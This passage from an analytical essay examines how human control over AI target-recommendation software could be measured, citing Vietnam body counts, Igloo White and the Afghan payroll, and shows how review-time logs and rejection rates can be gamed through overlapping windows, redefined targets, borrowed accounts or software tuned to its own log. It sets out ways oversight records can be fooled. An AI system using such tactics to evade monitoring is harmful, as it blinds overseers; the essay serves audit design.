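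By September the United States and Russia had also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). An international rule is therefore unlikely before 2028, and nobody has proposed in these drafts that it include a number.

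### Four things a headquarters could count

The American rules on training and on stopping an engagement suggest measuring review time and rejection rate. They don't set a minimum review time or a rejection rate, but software that proposes targets could record both.

| Candidate measure | What it would record | How it could look good without control |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Seconds a proposed target stays open on a reviewer's screen | The reviewer looks at something else |
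| Rejection rate | Share of proposed targets that reviewers refuse | Reviewers refuse some at random |
| Training | Share of operators with a current certificate | Operators have the certificate but not the skill |
| Ability to abort | Share of tests in which an operator stops the weapon in time | The tests are easier than combat |

The rejection rate is the hardest to interpret. If software proposes 2,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, reviewers who find every mistake will reject 100, or 5 per cent. Reviewers who reject 5 per cent at random will also reject 100, but on average they will catch only five of the mistakes. A low rate could mean either that the software is good or that the reviewers approve whatever they see. If headquarters set a minimum rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound targets.

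Review time at least has an obvious connection with judgment, because weighing evidence takes time. A short review time can rule out control more easily than a long one can establish it. Three seconds is probably too short to check a satellite image, but a reviewer who takes three minutes may spend two of them on a phone call.

### The argument for expecting gaming

The case for expecting officers to game such a measure has four premises.

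1. Any measure of human control is a proxy.
2. The unit being measured produces the data.
3. The unit's permission to use a weapon, its pace of operations or its officers' careers depend on the result.
4. No independent count exists.

If all four premises hold, we should expect gaming. Past cases support this conclusion but don't prove it, because an honest officer can resist all of these pressures. It also matters which premises led to the gaming in those cases, since a government might be able to change one of them.

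Officers gamed the body count, which was a proxy for progress in the war. The weekly totals of Americans killed in combat directly measured what people wanted to know, and they stayed quite accurate. The Afghan payroll was also close to a direct count of soldiers, but commanders filled it with the names of men who weren't serving. A direct measure can therefore still be falsified, but it is harder to satisfy by distorting conduct, because the actions that raise the number also achieve its purpose.

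Human judgment can't be observed directly, so review time and rejection rate are only proxies for it. The ability to abort comes closest to a direct measure, because an inspector can tell an operator to stop a weapon and see whether it stops. But the result applies only to the test conditions, and in combat an enemy may jam the link.

**Who produces the data.** In Vietnam, American units did their own body counts, and their commanders wanted high numbers. The American officers who graded Iraqi battalions rated fewer of them at the top level in 2005, which is some evidence that graders from outside the unit will report bad news. But American mentors also graded the Afghan police in Baghlan-e Jadid, whom they needed to succeed, and the police kept their top rating until shortly before the district fell apart. The premise is therefore stronger if it covers anyone with a stake in the result.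 For a measure of human control, that would include the reviewers, their commander and probably the office that bought the software.

**What depends on the result.** Much depended on the body count in General Ewell's division in the Mekong Delta. Advisers in Vietnam had little to gain from their hamlet grades in 1967, and the 1968 study found only modest inflation, which seemed to come more from the advisers' ignorance than from ambition.

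An October 2026 GAO report on ten Pentagon projects that use artificial intelligence gives some support to the same idea. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) relates that four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The officials gave these unflattering answers about their own projects to an auditor whose survey did not decide whether the projects could continue. Ten people are too few to show much, and they might have been less candid if a weapon's approval had depended on their replies.

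A mandatory measure of control could easily carry such consequences. If a unit had to reach a minimum score before using a weapon, it would lose the weapon by reporting a low one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which artificial intelligence is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". The doctrine also describes systems that start actions themselves while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true under the doctrine, but a reviewer who takes longer over each decision slows the operations that the doctrine is meant to speed up.

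**Independent counts.** Nobody outside the Afghan ministries had a reliable count of the country's soldiers, so ghost soldiers stayed on the payroll for years. In Iraq in 2007, outside figures for civilian deaths let critics challenge General Petraeus's percentages within days, and nobody has shown that his command invented or hid deaths.

No outside body measures how much control American reviewers exercise. The Pentagon office that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous systems, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A government could fix these shortages of staff and money.

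An evaluator could also measure control more directly by planting proposals known to be wrong in the reviewers' queue during an exercise, such as an ambulance labelled as a missile launcher, and counting how many the reviewers rejected. Reviewers who expected a test might look harder than usual, but the rejection rate for planted mistakes would be much more informative than the rate for all targets.

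The past cases look like this when compared on all four premises.

| Case | Proxy | Reporter has a stake | Much depends on the result | No independent count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam body count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Widespread false reports |
| Hamlet grades, 1967 | Yes | Some | Little | Mostly | Modest upward bias |
| Afghan payroll | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many ghost soldiers |
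| Iraqi civilian deaths, 2007 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed totals, no proven falsification |
| American combat deaths in Vietnam | No | Yes | Yes | No | Quite accurate |

False entry was widespread only in the two cases where much depended on the result and nobody outside could check it. That makes high stakes and the lack of outside checking the premises to worry about most. The five cases cannot show more than that, because they also differ in country, decade and subject. American combat deaths, for example, were easier to count accurately than enemy deaths, whatever the incentives.

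### A floor and a score

The body count is a poor guide in one respect, because every additional body brought more credit and officers had no reason to stop at any particular number. A safeguard usually sets a minimum. A unit that must review each target for 30 seconds gains nothing by taking 31, so officers who cheat will try to just meet the requirement, as some English ambulance services did with their eight-minute target.

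Readiness reporting is the closer comparison. A commander needs enough working trucks to reach the next band, and a few extra don't change his grade. Officers also sometimes report bad news gladly, as the Army's chief of staff did in 1980 when he wanted more money. A unit with too few reviewers might do the same if headquarters responded by sending more, but if headquarters took the weapon away instead, the commander would have a strong reason to report that he had met the required minimum.

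Even so, the comparison with readiness is incomplete, because a targeting unit may be judged on a score as well as held to a minimum standard. Its commander could win praise for the number of targets the unit handles, and the review rule would hold that number down. Operation Speedy Express had a similar conflict between a score, the body count, and a safeguard, the rule protecting villages from artillery. By the anonymous sergeant's account, a battalion commander invented a fight to get round that rule.

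A better reason for optimism is that commanders have an interest in real control over a weapon as well as in reporting it. An officer who invented enemy dead seldom suffered for it, but a commander without real control may hit his own troops or be investigated. That ought to reduce gaming, though it won't remove it. The captain who reported vehicles ready when he expected them to break down also had an interest in vehicles that worked, and he still misreported them.

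Inspection should be easier too, because reviewers may work in a headquarters that an inspector can visit, but secrecy is the obstacle. Bloomberg found that the public could get only the outdated 2018 edition of the targeting doctrine, so outsiders would probably not see the review records either.

### Two reviewers and 4,000 targets

Suppose that a headquarters requires a person to keep each proposed target open on screen for at least 30 seconds before approving or rejecting it. Two reviewers work an eight-hour shift, and the software proposes 4,000 targets. Together they have 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds:

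time available per target = 57,600 ÷ 4,000 = 14.4 seconds

The rule requires 120,000 seconds of review, more than twice what the reviewers have. They could review 1,920 targets, or 48 per cent, if they worked honestly on one target at a time without a break. The unit would need five reviewers to review every target.

But the software records how long each window is open, not what the reviewer is looking at. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer's 2,000 targets need 60,000 seconds of open window, and a shift has only 28,800. If each reviewer usually keeps two windows open at once and occasionally three, the log will show the full 30 seconds for every target.

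| Targets proposed in the shift | Seconds available for each | Share that two reviewers can honestly finish | Average windows each must keep open to show full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1,920 | 30.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 19.2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 14.4 | 48% | 2.1 |

Nobody has lied, since each window was open for as long as the log shows, but the workload has made compliance nominal. Army companies that had more required training than days to complete it were in much the same position. The rule could help in the table's 1,000-target case, where reviewers have time to spare and the floor might stop a lazy or tired one from approving everything at a glance.

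This example uses a deliberately high pace. IANS gives a figure of nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours for the war in Iran. At that rate, two reviewers on duty at all times could have spent almost three minutes on each target, so they could easily have met a 30-second rule. If the figure covers only the targets American forces struck, reviewers would also have had to look at the rejected ones, which would have left less time for each.

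### What each kind of gaming would look like

The same unit could game its rule in five ways, and each would leave a different trace.

Overlapping windows are a form of distorted conduct. If reviewers respond to the rule by overlapping windows, recorded times will bunch just above 30 seconds on quiet and busy shifts alike, and reviewers will catch no more planted mistakes than before. Longer reviews for difficult targets, together with a better catch rate, would refute the prediction. The catch rate matters more, because the U.S. Department of Defense says the directive exists to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

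The unit would start by redefining "target". If it counted ten vehicles parked together as one target, its 4,000 proposals might become 400. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take three hours and 20 minutes of the 16 hours available, and the log would show full compliance even though the review averaged three seconds per vehicle.

A unit could also count an earlier decision as the human judgment. In a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate argues that once planners have determined the specific target, the human "critical targeting judgment" has already taken place. That is reasonable for a commander who chose a bridge an hour ago, but a less careful unit could apply it to a list that somebody approved last week. Definitions of the weapons themselves also leave room for gaming, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "no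 one can agree on what 'autonomous weapons' means." The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only proposes targets to a person may fall outside it. CSIS wants the whole chain from finding a target to striking it treated as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

The prediction is that once a required minimum takes effect, the share of targets subject to individual review will fall, and that an analyst who applies the old definition will find much less change in how the unit works than appears in the reported figures. A steady share would refute this prediction, as would evidence that the newly exempt targets had needed no separate review.

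Discretionary upgrades would occur if commanders could certify that a review of less than 30 seconds had been appropriate. Some of these certificates would be right, because a reviewer who has watched a launcher all morning doesn't need half a minute to recognize it again. Commanders could also certify that 30 seconds had been too short for a difficult case. If they are gaming the rule, certificates for short reviews will greatly outnumber certificates that 30 seconds was too short, and will cluster on the busiest shifts. The prediction fails if the two kinds are roughly balanced, or if reviewers on the excused shifts catch as many planted mistakes as everyone else. To test it, headquarters would have to keep the recorded times as well as the commanders' verdicts.

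A command that publishes selectively to hide bad results will classify, delay or end the figures soon after they drop below the floor, or after a strike that kills many civilians. Continued publication through a bad year would be strong evidence against selective publication. Ending the figures while they were still good would also be evidence against it, since there is an honest argument for secrecy. An enemy who knew how many targets a unit could review in a shift could try to overwhelm the reviewers with decoys.

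If headquarters notices the overlapping windows and forbids them, false entries become more likely. The two reviewers can then honestly report at most 48 per cent compliance, and can reach 100 per cent only by recording reviews that never took place. They could do this by logging in with the accounts of off-duty colleagues. At 4,000 targets the work takes five people, so they would need at least three extra names. Busy shifts should then show more reviewers in the log than on the duty roster or in the building's entry records. If the names match and reported compliance falls to about 48 per cent, the reviewers are telling the truth. Whether they could borrow their colleagues' accounts depends on who controls the log.

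## Whether automated logging is harder to game than self-reporting

Automated logging, in which a system records what people do as they use it, is the obvious remedy for metrics that depend on officers reporting honestly about themselves. A reviewer can still put a false name in the log by borrowing a colleague's account, though the rest of the log may be accurate. That leaves less room for gaming than the body count did, when a commander could radio in any number he liked.

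### The case for logs

People can write a report without checking what happened, or before it has happened. Schwarzkopf gave his figure of 250 bodies to callers who knew he had not counted. In the Army brigade where companies filed a report on Wednesday that was due on Friday, officers described events that had not happened yet. Software that logs when a reviewer opens and closes each target can't record those times in advance, and it keeps the records of bad shifts as well as good ones.

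Automated logging also means that people seeking promotion don't write the individual entries. Those who configure the software do have promotions to win, but they must choose its settings before they know which entries will embarrass them.

Automated logging takes none of the reviewer's time. Wong and Gerras traced much of the Army's false reporting to officers who had more requirements than they had time to meet. Logging spares officers from having to certify each requirement, and so from the temptation to certify what they never did, though it doesn't reduce the number of requirements.

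A log is also much more detailed than a report. A monthly report might show that reviewers met the 30-second rule 97 per cent of the time. An analyst with the individual entries can look for a suspicious spike at 30 seconds, as inspectors of English ambulance services did at eight minutes, or recalculate the result under a different definition of a review.

### How a tamper-evident log works

None of this helps much if the unit can edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. The entries form what engineers call a hash chain, in which changing one entry alters every later fingerprint.

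A toy version needs only arithmetic. Start with 1, multiply by 31, add the seconds the reviewer took, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

new fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + seconds) ÷ 97

Suppose a reviewer spends 34, 9 and 41 seconds on three targets, and an officer later changes the 9 to 30 to meet the rule.

| Review | Seconds recorded | Fingerprint | Seconds after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
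|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 65 | 34 | 65 |
| 2 | 9 | 84 | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 41 | 26 | 41 | 95 |

If an inspector elsewhere wrote down the final fingerprint, 26, when the shift ended, he will see that the altered log gives 95 instead. This toy example is easy to defeat, because changing the last review to 69 seconds would bring the fingerprint back to 26. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints run to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

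The inspector's copy matters as much as the hash chain itself, because an officer who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate the chain from that point, leaving a log that looks consistent. If the system sends its latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, he has at most an hour to alter an entry undetected. Even then, the chain protects entries only from later changes, so it cannot be used to detect an entry that was false when it was logged.

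### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The United States tried a largely automated battlefield record during the Vietnam War. Under the Igloo White programme, aircraft dropped microphones and ground-vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to the South. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts worked out the speed and direction of truck convoys. The Air Force used this information in Commando Hunt, a series of bombing campaigns from 1968 to 1972.

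The sensors recorded movement but not whether trucks were destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) quotes an Air Force general who explained in 1971 that crews bombed a zone because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". Gunships, the most effective aircraft against trucks, mostly found their own targets with infrared and other sensors. Nalty writes in *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history, that American analysts had little more than tallies of explosions to verify the damage.

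Over four dry seasons the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The magazine gives rounded claims for three of those seasons, which leaves about 10,000 for the last. It also reports that, according to Senate staff, most American officials, even Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had a formula that discounted them by 75 per cent.

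| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | Less 30 per cent | Less 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Neither discount was a measurement, and the magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, calls the 75 per cent formula arbitrary. But the gap between 14,000 and 5,000 shows how little anyone knew about the campaign's results, even with the most powerful computers then available.

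Import figures offer a rough check. Nalty reports that North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, so the claim for 1970–71 was more than three times a year's supply. The Senate staff added that the claim greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The claims include damaged trucks, though, and a crew could repair one in time for another aircraft to hit it, so the total is less absurd than it sounds. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, found that the trucks claimed as destroyed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported, but admitted that this did not prove the claims. The match is weak support because a government may import trucks for an offensive as well as to replace losses. Most of the trucks the Soviet Union supplied for 1971 arrived well before North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972.

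The men who ran the campaign also had doubts. Major General Alton Slay, the deputy chief of staff for operations at Seventh Air Force, said he did not think anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with Commando Bolt, the technique of using sensor signals to direct aircraft against convoys at night. He also called the B-57G, a bomber modified for night attacks, a "disaster". Yet in 1970–71 its squadron was credited with 2,103 trucks, nearly one for every hour on patrol.

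Crews need not have lied, because a crew that sees a flash in the dark after dropping a bomb can honestly believe it has hit a truck. Automation made the problem harder to see, because precise records of the trucks' locations made guesses about what happened to them seem more reliable. A log of review times could similarly make guesses about whether a person exercised judgment seem more reliable.

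The sensors could also record traffic only on roads where someone had placed them. After the 1972 invasion C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that "our estimates were in error". He blamed the assumption that sensors covered the road network, when they covered only the known roads that trucks could use. The North Vietnamese also destroyed some sensors, drove animals past others and hung up buckets of urine to fool the devices that detected people by smell.

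Comparing kills with traffic would not have helped much, because the traffic estimates came from the same source. Project CHECO (2020), a republished Air Force study of the air war in Laos, reports that the sensors were still the main source for estimates of enemy supply movements in southern Laos in 1970–71. If a convoy used an unknown road, it was missing from the estimates of both what had set out and what had got through.

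### The Afghan payroll system

The Afghan Personnel and Pay System was a more direct attempt to replace officers' reports with software. The American training command ordered it in 2016 to stop commanders from collecting the wages of ghost soldiers. It was meant to link each soldier's record to an approved post and a biometric identity, and to calculate his pay from his attendance. The Pentagon reported spending $64.8 million on the contract.

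SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) questioned about $232 million in salary payments made after October 2018. Of that, $191.9 million was for pay that the command had calculated outside the system, and the other $40.1 million was what it paid beyond the amounts in the system's monthly reports. The audit shows that the records could not support the payments, not that the money was stolen, and some of it probably reached real soldiers.

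People got around the system mainly by not using it. Of the command's 28 letters authorizing salary money, 16 included amounts from outside the software. In November 2019, a month after declaring the system fully operational, the command paid $87.8 million for two months' salaries, which it calculated by multiplying an average of $487.79 by an estimated 180,000 people. It had already sent $32.4 million for ten months' pay to people who were not in the system. Pentagon officials said the aim might have been to protect morale or avoid bad publicity.

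From 2020, Congress allowed American money to pay only people enrolled in the system, but the command's letters still included sums for soldiers "not in APPS" (the system's initials). The Pentagon had a reasonable explanation for some of these sums. Afghan law entitled recruits to pay during training, but officials said the software could not assign them a post until they finished. A system that can't handle legitimate cases needs exceptions, which dishonest commanders can also use.

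The records inside the system were unreliable too. Afghan ministry staff entered the personnel details and attendance, so the software could correctly calculate pay for a man who did not exist. The DOD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that, as of December 2018, the command had not validated the personnel records added to the system. SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers in 175,195 records and another 1,009 that were plainly invalid, such as "X" and "0". One soldier's record gave 2050 as the year he joined the force.

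The contract required an electronic link to the biometric database, which would have made it much harder to invent a soldier. The link did not exist when the Afghan government fell. In one week's data, SIGAR found 7,714 people whose control numbers did not appear in the biometric records, and the command had paid them at least $11.3 million. The Pentagon said it had compared the two databases by hand and removed more than 20,000 people, but gave SIGAR no documents to support this.

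The Afghan finance ministry could also change the list telling banks whom to pay after the software had produced it. Pentagon officials described such changes as "really undetectable as long as the bottom line funding numbers remained the same". If the software had sent the banks and the Americans a digital fingerprint of each list, they could have detected these changes, because moving $200 from one soldier to another would have changed the fingerprint even though the total stayed the same. The fingerprint would not have exposed ghost soldiers who were already on the list.

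The audit also contains the best evidence in favour of electronic records. SIGAR's staff, working in Arlington, Virginia, used the data to find the duplicate identities, the unauthorized units and the missing bank accounts. The body count could not have been checked this way, because a radioed total has no entries to compare. The Pentagon also maintained that the system had helped reduce corruption by accurately calculating personnel's pay. But the audit came out in July 2022, 11 months after the army it examined had ceased to exist.

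The command could have found much of this sooner by checking the central bank account that salaries passed through. The finance ministry had agreed to give it access, but officials overseeing the payroll did not know they had that right. When SIGAR asked for the files showing who was owed money and who had received it, the command had none for October 2018 to November 2019, a period in which it paid out more than $600 million. Officials later said that the personnel and biometric databases had been destroyed during the withdrawal.

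### Five kinds of gaming against a sealed log

Automated logging is most effective against falsified records. With a sealed log and an outside copy of its cryptographic hashes, a unit can't invent a review afterwards, backdate one, or lengthen a short one without leaving evidence. It can still enter false information in the first place, for example by using a borrowed account or inventing a soldier. A fingerprint reader or a camera at the desk would make this harder, though reviewers might reasonably resent being filmed all day.

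Automated logging does almost nothing to stop people from gaming a metric by changing what they do. If reviewers keep two windows open at once, the log accurately records that they did. Logging may even encourage this kind of gaming, because people who can no longer write down a false number have more reason to produce an accurate but meaningless one. Logs do leave better evidence than self-reports, since an analyst can see that the windows overlapped, but only if someone chose to log which window was in front.

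Whether analysts can reverse a redefinition depends on how much detail the log keeps. If it records each vehicle, they can undo a decision to count ten parked vehicles as one target. The Pentagon's analysts could rescore South Vietnam's hamlets in the same way because the redesigned system had stored advisers' answers. If the software records only "targets", the redefinition happens before anything is logged, and analysts cannot recalculate the count.

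Logging can't stop a commander from upgrading a result at his discretion, and it shouldn't, because some short reviews are sound. But it can keep the original review time alongside his decision and his reason, as Army readiness reports do with the calculated and final grades. He can then no longer hide the upgrade, but an inspector still has to judge whether it was right.

Selective publication is the hardest to assess. A command that controls access can classify a sealed log as easily as a typed report. But it could publish the log's fingerprint each month without revealing any targets. If it released the log years later, anyone could check whether a bad week had been removed, and outsiders would notice at once if it stopped publishing the fingerprints. That would answer part of the argument for secrecy, but the public would have no figures until the log was released.

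### What the current proposals would log

In most of these cases, the outcome depends on someone's earlier decision about what to log. The Senate committee's defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help an investigator learn why software proposed a building that turned out to be a school. They would not by themselves show whether the reviewer read the software's explanation, since a unit could keep a complete record of what the software did and almost none of what the reviewer did.

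United Nations negotiators dropped the call for traceable effects, which had come closest to requiring a log. Even a requirement to keep records would not ensure that anyone used them, since some of the officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

### Software tuned to its own log

If headquarters judges a targeting system by its log of review times, the contractor has a reason to improve the logged times. The simplest way is to disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds. Every approval then meets a 30-second minimum, even if the reviewer has already decided and is just waiting for the button. The delay might make a few people look again, but the log doesn't show which ones did.

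Tuning can also be well intentioned. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers catch 60 of the mistakes, so they reject 6 per cent of the targets and approve 940, including 40 that are wrong. The contractor studies the rejections and trains the software to stop proposing targets of that kind. The software now proposes only the other 940, and the reviewers approve them all.

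| | Proposed | Rejected | Approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 940 | 40 |
| After the change | 940 | 0 | 940 | 40 |

The new version is better because it saves the reviewers work, but it hasn't reduced the number of wrong targets that get through, and it has removed the evidence that the software makes mistakes. A commander who reads the log might conclude that reviewers add nothing and give them less time. The remaining 40 mistakes are the ones reviewers find hardest to see, so training software on reviewers' decisions can't remove them. Removing them requires evidence from outside the log, such as an investigation after a strike.

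### Sampling and replay

An outside inspector can draw entries from the log at random and replay them, giving another reviewer the same images and explanation without the time pressure, and then compare the two decisions. If 5 per cent of the reviews in a large log were empty, and replay could identify an empty review, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That holds whether the log contains 4,000 entries or 400,000, so the inspector's workload need not grow with the pace of operations.

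The unit should hand over the fingerprint before the inspector draws his sample, because otherwise it could alter the entries he asks for.

The Air Force recorded the sound from Igloo White's microphones, and replaying a sample of the tapes could have tested at least some of the claimed truck kills. The journalist Paul Dickson heard one tape of an attack on a truck park, in which a jet approaches, several bombs explode, and the surviving trucks drive away. An engine still running after an attack meant that a truck still worked. This check would have missed damaged trucks that stood silent, and most attacks probably took place out of range of a microphone.

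For replay to work, the log must preserve what was on the reviewer's screen, including the software version, and not just how long he looked at it. Two careful people can disagree about a blurred image, so a different answer on replay doesn't prove that the original reviewer failed to think. An inspector who knows that a strike killed civilians will find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time, which is a reason to mix such cases with ordinary ones and not tell him which are which.

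He also needs the authority to see secret records and to publish at least his totals. SIGAR had a legal mandate and its own staff but still received only some of the files it asked for.
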